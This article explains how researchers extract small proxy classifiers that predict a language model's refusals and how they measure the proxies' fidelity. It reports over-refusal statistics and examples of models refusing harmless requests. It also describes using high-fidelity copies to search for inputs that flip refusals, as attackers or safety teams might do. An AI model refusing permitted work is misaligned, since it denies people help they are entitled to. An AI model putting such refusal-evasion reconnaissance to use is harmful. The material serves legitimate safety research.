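# Measuring Whether an Extracted Proxy Matches a Language Model's Internal Safety Decision

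## What an extracted proxy is and what fidelity means

An extracted proxy is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model, the target model, will refuse a request or comply with it. Researchers build one by recording the target model's decisions on a large set of requests and training the classifier to reproduce them. The proxy is far smaller than the target model, so it is easier to inspect and takes less compute to run. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the target model's decisions, including the decisions the target model got wrong.

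A language model reads text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token in each, so a question of twenty tokens produces more than a million numbers. A human reader can learn little from any single number. But the hidden states at a given layer are the only input to the later layers, so they must already contain whatever makes a refusal likely.

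Models learn to refuse through safety training. A model trained only on web text will try to continue almost any request, including one for bomb-making instructions, so developers train it further on how to respond to harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The company has since changed its method because many requests fit neither response. OpenAI's shorter public account, which has the same title, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That user might be preparing for July 4th or building explosives. The newer training aims for as much help as is safe, so it is harder than before to tell whether a model has refused.

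Safety training also leads models to refuse requests that they should answer, an error known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program but can look like a question about killing a snake. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two test sets of such prompts: XSTest, with 250 hand-written safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 benign prompts that look toxic.

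Some recent models almost never refuse harmless single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an over-refusal rate of 0% through the programming interface and 0.34% on the company's chat site. The model made the opposite error more often. Under deliberately strict grading, its responses to about 5% of harmful requests sent through the programming interface counted as facilitating the harm. Anthropic ran these tests without the product's outer safeguards, so the figures describe the model's own behavior, which is what a proxy has to match.

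### How researchers build a proxy

Extracting a proxy starts with a collection of prompts. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a full procedure in an appendix, starting with 5,234 samples from seven public datasets. Some are jailbreak prompts, which try to bypass a model's safety training. Others come from over-refusal test sets or ordinary harmless conversation. The mix matters because a classifier trained only on clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts learns little about the cases in between.

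Next, the researchers run the target model on every prompt and record whether it refused. In this case, a second language model labeled each response as a refusal or not, which gave 2,728 refusals and 2,506 non-refusals. The researchers record one decision per prompt, although a model that picks its words partly at random may refuse on one run and comply on the next.

The researchers then save a hidden state for each prompt, from one layer and one token position. The appendix specifies the last layer and the token where the model finishes its private reasoning and is about to answer. Each prompt is now represented by a row of numbers and a label.

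On these rows the researchers train a linear head. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to move the score toward 1 on prompts the model refused and toward 0 on prompts it answered. The 2025 recipe used twenty passes through the training prompts, four prompts at a time. A more complex classifier might fit the labels better, but it could also learn which requests deserve refusal on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the target model. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes this case for linear probes (a probe is any small classifier trained on hidden states), but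 notes that simplicity only makes the problem less likely.

The head produces a score, which counts as a predicted refusal if it is above a chosen threshold. One half is the obvious choice. A lower threshold catches more of the model's refusals but also produces more false alarms.

Finally, the researchers test the proxy on held-out prompts, which were not used to train it, and measure how often its decision matches the model's. The 2025 probe matched the model on 89.19% of these prompts. The paper reports this figure as accuracy, the usual term in machine learning, but it measures fidelity because the labels are the model's own decisions.

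Hidden states are available only to people who can run the model themselves. Reuter and Schulze (2023) couldn't do this with ChatGPT, so in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* they built their proxy using only the text of the prompts. They labeled 1,706 of ChatGPT's responses by hand and trained a classifier to recognize refusals, which it did with 96% accuracy. They used that classifier to label the responses to another 10,000 questions, then trained a second classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. The second classifier was right 76% of the time on 985 hand-labeled questions.

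### The label is what the model did

In both projects the training label records what the model did, whether or not it should have done it. This label is easy to confuse with others that often come with the prompts. Reuter and Schulze took most of their questions from a dataset in which the question-and-answer site Quora had marked each one as sincere or insincere, where insincere questions were meant to shock or to state an opinion. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. It refused to say how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be, which Quora had marked as sincere, and it answered "Does America really exist?", which Quora had marked as insincere. A faithful proxy for ChatGPT has to predict a refusal for the uranium question, whereas a classifier trained on Quora's labels would learn to predict whether a question is sincere.

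*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent the harmfulness of a request along one direction in their hidden states and refusal along another. Pushing hidden states along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its assessment of whether the request was harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar split in a multilingual model. The signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is weak and peaks at layer 9, while the change that accompanies a refusal keeps growing into the late layers and points in an almost unrelated direction. So a probe trained on harm labels and a probe trained on refusal labels can detect different things in the same network.

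### Three goals for a copy

The standard vocabulary comes from computer security. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who query someone else's model and use the answers to build a copy. They distinguished three goals such an attacker might have. In the notation used here, $T(x)$ is the target model's decision on prompt $x$, and $P(x)$ is the proxy's prediction.

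The most demanding goal is functional equivalence, which requires the two to agree on every possible input:

$$P(x) = T(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Fidelity asks for agreement on inputs drawn from some stated distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[P(x) = T(x)\right]$$

Task accuracy leaves the target model out of the formula. It compares the proxy with a correct answer $y$ that comes from outside, such as a human judgment that a request is harmful and calls for refusal:

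$$\text{task accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\left[P(x) = y\right]$$

Researchers estimate the last two by counting matches on a test set. Jagielski and colleagues' definition of fidelity allows any measure of similarity, although they use label agreement themselves. Research on copying whole language models needs a broader measure than that. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) scores fidelity by how similar 3,000 pairs of responses are in wording and meaning, and separately reports the copy's average accuracy on six tasks.

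Functional equivalence is unattainable for a safety proxy, and testing cannot confirm it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks can differ in behavior on only a tiny fraction of inputs, so a test misses the difference unless it queries one of those inputs. If each input feature can take 256 values, as a pixel's brightness can, a network only twelve units wide can confine its unusual behavior to about one input in four billion. Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with their full weights, so no known method is fast in every case.

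Fidelity is always relative to a distribution of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues draw a curve that matches the target at every data point but differs from it in between, so its fidelity is perfect on those points and would be lower on a different set. A fidelity of 89% therefore applies to a specific proxy, target model and collection of prompts, and it can change when the prompts change even if both classifiers stay the same.

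### Ten prompts, two proxies

Fidelity and task accuracy differ when the target model makes mistakes. For example, a hypothetical model might get four out of ten prompts wrong by helping with two harmful requests and refusing two harmless ones. Proxy A copies the model's decisions, while Proxy B follows the outside labels.

| Prompt | Outside label | Target model | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
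| Give me steps for making a pipe bomb | harmful | refuses | refuse | refuse |
| Write a threatening letter to my ex-wife | harmful | refuses | refuse | refuse |
| Write an email that tricks people into giving me their bank passwords | harmful | refuses | refuse | refuse |
| Forge a doctor's note to get me out of jury duty | harmful | complies | comply | refuse |
| Write fifty fake reviews of my restaurant | harmful | complies | comply | refuse |
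| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | refuses | refuse | comply |
| Which poisons appear in Agatha Christie's novels? | harmless | refuses | refuse | comply |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | harmless | complies | comply | comply |
| Explain how vaccines work | harmless | complies | comply | comply |
| Translate this letter to my landlord | harmless | complies | comply | comply |

Proxy A matches the model on all ten prompts and the outside labels on six, so its fidelity is 100% and its task accuracy is 60%. Proxy B has 60% fidelity and 100% task accuracy. Proxy A is therefore the better choice for predicting what this model would do with the forged doctor's note, while Proxy B is better for judging whether the request was harmful.

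The two proxies differ only on the four prompts that the model got wrong. If a researcher had tested them on only the other six, both would have scored 100% on both measures, and the results would not have shown which one was the copy. When there are only two possible decisions, a perfect harm detector's fidelity always equals the target model's own task accuracy.

Models differ in how often their decisions depart from the harm labels. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to generate responses to 11,000 prompts and labeled each response. The model refused 32.0% of the prompts. It failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. These figures imply that about half of the prompts were harmful and that the model's decisions matched the harm labels about 81% of the time. A perfect harm detector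 built without access to this model would therefore have about 81% fidelity, which is also the task accuracy a perfect copy of the model would have.

The gap is much narrower for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose a test set contained equal numbers of harmful and benign requests like those in Anthropic's evaluation, and we counted every harmless response to a harmful request as a refusal. A perfect harm detector would then agree with the model about 97% of the time. The better a model behaves on the test prompts, the less a high fidelity score helps distinguish a copy of the model from a good harm detector.

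### What people want proxies for

One use of a proxy is to explain refusals. A language model has billions of weights, while a simple proxy may have few enough for a person to read through. Reuter and Schulze found that "trump", plural demographic terms such as "girls" and "muslims", and insults such as "stupid" pushed a simple version of their classifier toward predicting a refusal, while "what are" at the start of a question pushed it away from one. These results are informative about ChatGPT only to the extent that the proxy matches ChatGPT, and this version was wrong about one question in four.

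Extracted proxies can also monitor a model with little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes started out as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a network's hidden states contain and at which layer. Developers have since turned them into safety monitors. The alternative is to have a second language model read every input and output, which takes more compute and adds delay. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe saves compute by reusing hidden states the target model has already computed, and that it can score every token as the model writes it. Researchers at Anthropic have also studied two-stage systems, in which a lightweight filter clears the inputs that are almost certainly safe and a larger model examines the rest.

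High fidelity can be the wrong goal for a monitor, though, because a monitor that perfectly copied the model's refusals would miss every harmful request that the model answers. The safety detector in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* is a small classifier that reads the final hidden state to identify unsafe prompts, so that a more cautious model can handle them. The motivation was that ordinary models often identify a prompt as unsafe and answer it anyway. For this kind of detector, the right measure is task accuracy, not fidelity.

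Estimating robustness, meaning how well a model's refusals hold up when somebody tries to get around them, depends on fidelity. Searching for weak points is much faster in a small copy than in a large model. Jagielski and colleagues describe attackers who use a copy for reconnaissance. The attackers look for inputs that fool the copy and then try them on the original, and more of those inputs work on the original when the copy's fidelity is high. A safety team can use the same approach on its own model. If a small change to a request flips the proxy's prediction, a similar change may flip the model's decision too. But the estimate is only good if the same changes switch both the proxy and the model from refusal to compliance.

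In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) trained linear heads using only about a fifth of a model's layers and matched its refusals on unmodified prompts with an F1 above 0.8. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that drops with both missed refusals and false alarms. Such a close match from so few layers could mean that the researchers had found the part of the network where the decision takes shape. It could also mean that most of the prompts were easy to classify, and that a decent harm detector with no knowledge of the model would have done nearly as well. The F1 score alone does not show which explanation is right.

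## What counts as the model's decision and how stable it is

A language model outputs text, which researchers must label "refuse" or "comply" before they can test whether a proxy matches the model's decision. The label is often obvious, but some responses open with an apology and then give the instructions anyway, and others open with "Sure" and contain nothing useful. A labeling rule based on the apology marks the first kind as a refusal, while a rule based on the instructions marks it as compliance. Switching rules changes the proxy's measured fidelity even though the proxy and the target model stay the same.

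Even under a fixed labeling rule, a label from one response is only a sample of the model's behavior, because most models generate words partly at random. This randomness limits the fidelity any proxy can reach.

### Reading a decision from a response

The simplest rule looks only at how a response begins. The first token is rarely enough, since "I" can open either a refusal or an answer, but the first few often are. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench, and 87 of the model's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The rule did worse on the full set of 2,650 prompts, which included harmless requests and disguised harmful ones. It missed 2.5% of the refusals from Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, even though the researchers had extended their list of refusal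 openings for each model. Most of the missed refusals deflected the request, argued with it or used wording that was not on the list. Few began as if to comply and refused later.

Another common rule counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested a list of 31 such phrases on 200 responses from 32 models that had been asked to design toxins. Two people labeled every response, agreed on 90.5% of them and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 cases of compliance. Of the responses the rule flagged, 93.0% were refusals (its precision). But it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, a recall of 56.4%, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language.

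The researchers also tested two refusal judges, which are language models that read a response and label it. One was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with no special training for the task. The other was a much smaller model that the developers of the SORRY-Bench safety test trained on human labels. The κ column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for one no better than chance.

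| Method | Accuracy | κ | Refusal precision | Refusal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 77.5% | 0.54 | 93.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 0.88 | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 90.0% | 0.80 | 87.0% | 92.6% |

The two people's agreement had a κ of 0.81, so the small judge matched their final labels about as well as they had matched each other. With only 200 responses, each judge's accuracy has a margin of error of three or four percentage points. The gap between the two judges could therefore be partly due to chance, but the keyword rule's shortfall is too large for chance to explain.

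An earlier and larger check, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It collected 7,040 human labels and used 4,400 of them for testing. Agreement with the human labels (κ) was 0.37 for keyword search, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for the small trained judge. A judge can also fail without misunderstanding the text. Llama-3-8B scored −0.51 when prompted to reason step by step before judging, because the unsafe request often triggered a refusal instead of a verdict.

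How the labels are defined matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even with disclaimers. They count everything else as a refusal, including gibberish from a model that failed to decode an encrypted request. This makes sense for a safety test, because gibberish doesn't help with the unsafe request, but it is awkward for a proxy, which then has to predict confusion as well as refusal.

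*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) adds an "unusable" label and counts a response that offers a safe alternative as a refusal. The second choice matters for models trained to give such responses, such as OpenAI's newer ones. The paper's main judge had a κ of 0.88 with a second judge on 7,200 responses in six languages. Native speakers of the five Indian languages also reviewed 320 labels each. Their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in four of the languages but was 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. So a judge that works well in English may need a separate check in each language, and a few repeated prompts can greatly lower the measured agreement.

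Some researchers use three labels to avoid forcing partial answers into one of two. The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) sorted responses into helping, deflecting and refusing outright, and agreed with two human reviewers on 200 cases with κ values of 0.89 and 0.93. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses a more detailed taxonomy of refusals, and its judge chose the right basic label for 95 of 100 responses.

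*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Two judges from different developers labeled the responses of 21 models. They agreed closely on which harmless prompts the models had refused (κ = 0.85), but much less on how often the models had complied harmfully (the correlation between their estimates was 0.36). For example, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. It is therefore easier for a proxy to match whether a model refused than whether its answer was unsafe.

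Even a clear refusal may not come from the model. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), many calls to Claude Opus 5.5 returned a refusal code from a safety filter without a reason. On one task, the refusal rate was 89% when the prompt listed a gamble before a sure option and 1% when it listed the sure option first. If a separate filter makes such decisions, a proxy trained on the language model's hidden states has no access to their cause. A researcher who wants to copy only the model, rather than the whole product, has to remove these refusals from the data or turn the filter off.

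### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change when the prompt stays the same. He gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, without any jailbreak wording. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses tokens. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and at 1 it samples according to its own probabilities. The seed fixes the random draws.

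This gave 70,080 responses, which Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. The table shows the share of prompts whose label varied across the five runs at each temperature, and across all 20.

| Model | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
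| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Labels changed even at temperature 0, where every run should in theory give the same text. Small rounding differences on the GPUs can change which token the model picks, and the responses then diverge. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

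The judge also added noise. Larsen looked at prompts for which all five greedy responses were identical, so any change of label had to come from the judge. Haiku gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Running Haiku at its default temperature of 1 probably made its labels less consistent. Haiku and a second judge, a larger Llama model, gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 responses from two of the models (κ = 0.62). Their most common disagreement was over responses that the Llama judge labeled refusals and Haiku labeled partial.

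The flip rates overstate the problem for a proxy that predicts only two labels. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged it with refusal. A prompt also counts as flipped if one response in 20 differs from the rest, though such a prompt barely reduces a proxy's accuracy.

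The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. Any proxy will therefore look worse on a test set with many copyright requests than on a test set with many self-harm requests.

Most fidelity studies record one response per prompt, so it matters how often that response matches the model's usual decision. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Taking the majority of three responses at temperature 1.0 raised agreement to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority.

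Larsen tested only harmful requests and fairly small models. Howard and colleagues included harmless requests and some newer models, and turned the temperature up to 2.0 with sampling methods that keep the text coherent. On average, their seven models repeated 91.9% of the refusals they had given under greedy decoding. When they drew ten responses per prompt, the models gave at least one coherent response that was not a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model.

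A linear classifier that read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted the greedy decision with an AUROC of at least 0.992 for all seven models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. A proxy can thus predict the greedy decision almost perfectly and still poorly predict what a user who tries ten times will get.

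### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest fidelity that any proxy could reach, given this randomness. To derive it, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model refuses prompt $x$ at a stated temperature. A fixed proxy gives the same prediction every time. If it predicts refusal, it matches a fresh response with probability $p(x)$, and if it predicts compliance, with probability $1-p(x)$. The best it can do is to choose the likelier outcome, so over a distribution of prompts $\mathcal{D}_F$:

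$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\max\big(p(x),\, 1-p(x)\big)\right]$$

Adding randomness to the proxy doesn't help. A proxy that predicts refusal with probability $q$ matches with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. This is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. A second sample from the target model is just such a random predictor, with $q = p$, and it matches the first with probability

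$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The target model therefore agrees with itself no more often than the best fixed proxy agrees with it. Suppose that 90% of the prompts in a test set are settled, meaning that the model always refuses them or always answers them, and that it refuses each of the other 10% with probability 0.7. Then:

$$\text{ceiling} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 97\%$$

$$\text{self-agreement} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (0.7^2 + 0.3^2) = 95.8\%$$

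A proxy with 97% fidelity on this test set has no room left to improve. Its fidelity is higher than the model's agreement with itself because the proxy always predicts the more likely outcome.

Researchers can raise the ceiling by labeling each prompt with the majority of several responses. With three responses, an unsettled prompt in this example gets the label "refuse" 78.4% of the time, which raises the ceiling to 97.8%. The ceiling approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. But the proxy is then predicting the model's usual decision, which may differ from the single response a user receives.

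Larsen's data give a rough idea of how closely a proxy could match real models. His stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label, which is the highest agreement a fixed proxy could reach on that prompt. Averaged over the prompts at temperature 1.0, the index was 92.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96.4% for Gemma 3 12B. At temperature 0, both were close to 98.5%. The true ceilings for three labels are probably a little lower, because five runs per temperature make prompts look more stable than they are. For example, a prompt that the model refuses exactly half the time would score 69% on average instead of 50%. The ceilings for two labels would be higher, because some of the disagreement involves partial compliance.

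Errors by the refusal judge lower the ceiling further. Suppose the judge gives the wrong label at random to a fraction $e$ of responses, and let $c$ be the ceiling without such errors. The best proxy matches the recorded label when it has predicted the real decision and the judge is right, or when it has missed the decision and the judge is wrong:

$$c' = c(1-e) + (1-c)e$$

With a ceiling of 97% and a judge that errs 5% of the time, this gives 92.3%. If the judge errs 10% of the time, as the SORRY-Bench judge did in the check on 200 responses, it gives 87.6%. Most of a perfect proxy's remaining disagreement would then come from the judge's errors.

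Judge errors distort overall rates less than they distort fidelity. Quan and colleagues simulated their judge's mistakes 10,000 times, and their main measure of harmful output never moved by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Later steps in their procedure filtered out many of the refusals that the judge had wrongly let through. Fidelity compares labels one prompt at a time, so it doesn't benefit from this kind of filtering.

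The formula assumes that the judge's errors are random, but many are not. A model might decline medical questions so politely and indirectly that a keyword rule labels nearly all of those refusals as compliance. A proxy trained on these labels can learn to predict "comply" for medical questions, which matches the labels very well but is wrong about the model. These consistent errors don't lower measured fidelity, so researchers can find them only by having people read some of the responses.

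### When a reasoning model decides

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens long. A proxy can read the hidden states before this text begins, partway through it or at its end, and its predictions can differ depending on the position. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that, before the reasoning had finished, a linear probe on the hidden states could predict whether the final answer would be safe, and did so better than people or classifiers that read the reasoning text.

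Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* that the refusal signal changes abruptly over the course of the text. They trained a linear probe on last-layer hidden states at the final token before the answer. They labelled a response to a harmful request as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used ordinary answers to harmless requests as examples of compliance. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, rescaling positions to a 0 to 100 range to average over texts of different lengths.

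In models with weak safety training, the refusal score on harmful prompts rose gradually and then leveled off at about the same level as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and lead into the answer, a pattern called the refusal cliff. Reasoning models from the Phi and Qwen3 families, which were safer to begin with, had little or no cliff. In a model with a cliff, a probe read halfway through the reasoning would predict refusals for many prompts that the model goes on to answer.

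It is less clear that the model had decided to refuse and then changed course. All the refused examples in the training data were harmful requests and all the answered ones were harmless, so the probe may partly detect harm. The high score in the middle of the reasoning could mean that the model has recognized a dangerous request but not yet decided how to respond. The researchers also trained the probe only at the final token, and it may work differently at other tokens.

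There is better evidence that the last few tokens affect the outcome. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and Yin and colleagues looked for heads that lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Before the intervention, two of the models had given harmful answers to 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench prompts.

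In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the outcome is often predictable much earlier. They studied four open reasoning models and labeled a final answer a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers classified it as one. A probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. Because they scored harmful and harmless prompts separately, a probe that only detected harmful prompts would not have done this well.

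They also tested how much the rest of the reasoning could still change the answer. For each prompt, they generated eight reasoning texts, cut each one off after the first fifth, and had the model write eight final answers from that point. By their measure, two answers from the same fifth of the reasoning would match about nine times in ten. Still, turning the reasoning off changed the majority decision on up to 30% of the prompts, so a proxy built from a model's answers without reasoning may not fit the same model when it reasons. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that refusal in reasoning models depends on both the hidden states and the written reasoning.

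These findings are compatible. Ri and colleagues trained their probe at the position where they used it, whereas Yin and colleagues trained theirs at the end and applied it elsewhere. The differing patterns also appeared mostly in different models. Even in the four models where the outcome was predictable early, the hidden states of refusals and compliances were far apart at the start of the reasoning, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end. A probe that works at one position therefore needs retesting, and probably retraining, before use at another.

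The noise ceiling also depends on the position the proxy reads from. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning texts for a prompt always lead to refusal and the rest always lead to compliance. A proxy that reads only the prompt can match at most 70% of the responses, while one that reads the finished reasoning could match all of them. Reading later never lowers the ceiling, but it leaves less time to intervene. The probe in *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* reads the hidden state just as the model finishes reasoning, so its 89.19% fidelity applies to that moment. A monitor meant to stop a request before the model starts reasoning could do considerably worse.

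## Scores that measure agreement between a proxy and its target

The usual fidelity score, the percentage of inputs on which two classifiers give the same label, dates from research in the 1990s on explaining neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a program that approximates a trained network with a decision tree. TREPAN queries the network for labels and extends the tree where agreement could improve most. On four test problems, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of held-out examples. Craven and Shavlik reported accuracy separately, and on one DNA-sequence task the trees gave the right answer 87.6% of the time but matched their networks only 85.7% of the time.

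By 1995, fidelity was one of four standard criteria for judging rules extracted from a network, along with accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency between training runs. Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake. He proposed dropping fidelity when the goal is a good predictor and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time and so needs only local fidelity, meaning a close match on inputs similar to the one being explained.

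The same term is used in research on distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that students often match their teachers poorly, even when the two have identical designs. On simple images of handwritten digits, the student reached more than 99% agreement. On a harder set of photographs, agreement was much lower, although the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student language model's agreement with its teacher correlates only weakly with how well the student performs.

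### Counting matching labels

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to compare two classifiers' behavior and groups them mainly by how much of the output they use. The crudest method compares overall accuracy, so two classifiers that make entirely different mistakes can look identical. More detailed methods compare individual labels or the probabilities behind them. Some methods go beyond outputs, for example by testing whether an input designed to fool one model also fools the other.

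Raw agreement, the simplest comparison of labels, is the share of test prompts on which the proxy and the target model give the same label, so it runs from 0 to 1. Stanton and colleagues show how it can mislead, using a hypothetical example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore scores higher, even though neither model is a copy of the 95% model.

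Raw agreement also combines two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the number of prompts for which both proxy and target refuse, $b$ the number for which only the proxy predicts refusal, $c$ the number for which only the target refuses, and $d$ the number for which both comply. Then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+c} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

Here precision and recall are measured against the target's own decisions. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low. All three range from 0 to 1.

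Suppose a target model refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts, and a proxy catches 70 of those refusals and raises 30 false alarms. Raw agreement is 94%, but precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. A proxy that always predicted compliance would have 90% agreement and an F1 of 0.

F1 has a different weakness. Its formula omits $d$, the 870 prompts that both would answer, so the score depends on which decision the researcher treats as the one to detect. The same proxy has an F1 of 0.97 when scored on detecting compliance. F1 also rises with the refusal rate. When the target refuses a share $r$ of the prompts, a proxy that always predicts refusal has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$, which is 0.18 if the target refuses a tenth of them and 0.80 if it refuses two thirds. An F1 above 0.8, like the one Noirot Ferrand and colleagues reported for their partial-model classifiers, is therefore hard to interpret without the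 refusal rate. Cohen's kappa and related coefficients are designed to correct for this kind of baseline.

### What hard labels lose

A label of "refuse" or "comply" is called a hard label because it discards the probability behind it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) points out that with the usual threshold of one half, refusal probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "refuse". A proxy that gives 0.51 when the target's probability is 0.99 therefore gets full credit, despite an error of 48 percentage points. If the target's probability is 0.49, the same proxy gets no credit, although it is only two points off.

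For a language model, the target's probability $f(x)$ can be the share of responses to prompt $x$, sampled at a stated temperature, that are refusals. The proxy's probability, $g(x)$, is usually the score from its final layer. Burger cautions that a number between 0 and 1 is a probability forecast only if it refers to a defined event. Many linear probes produce such a score, but researchers often judge the probes only by the labels they predict. Yin and colleagues, for example, chose among versions of their probe by accuracy on validation examples.

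Some uses of a proxy depend on its probabilities. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes training a classifier on a safe model's decisions and using its refusal probabilities as training signals for a less safe model. If the classifier gave 0.51 where it should have given 0.99, the less safe model would receive a much weaker signal, and raw agreement would not reveal the problem.

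### Comparing probabilities

The most direct way to keep this information is to average the squared gap between the two probabilities over all $n$ test prompts:

$$D(g,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2$$

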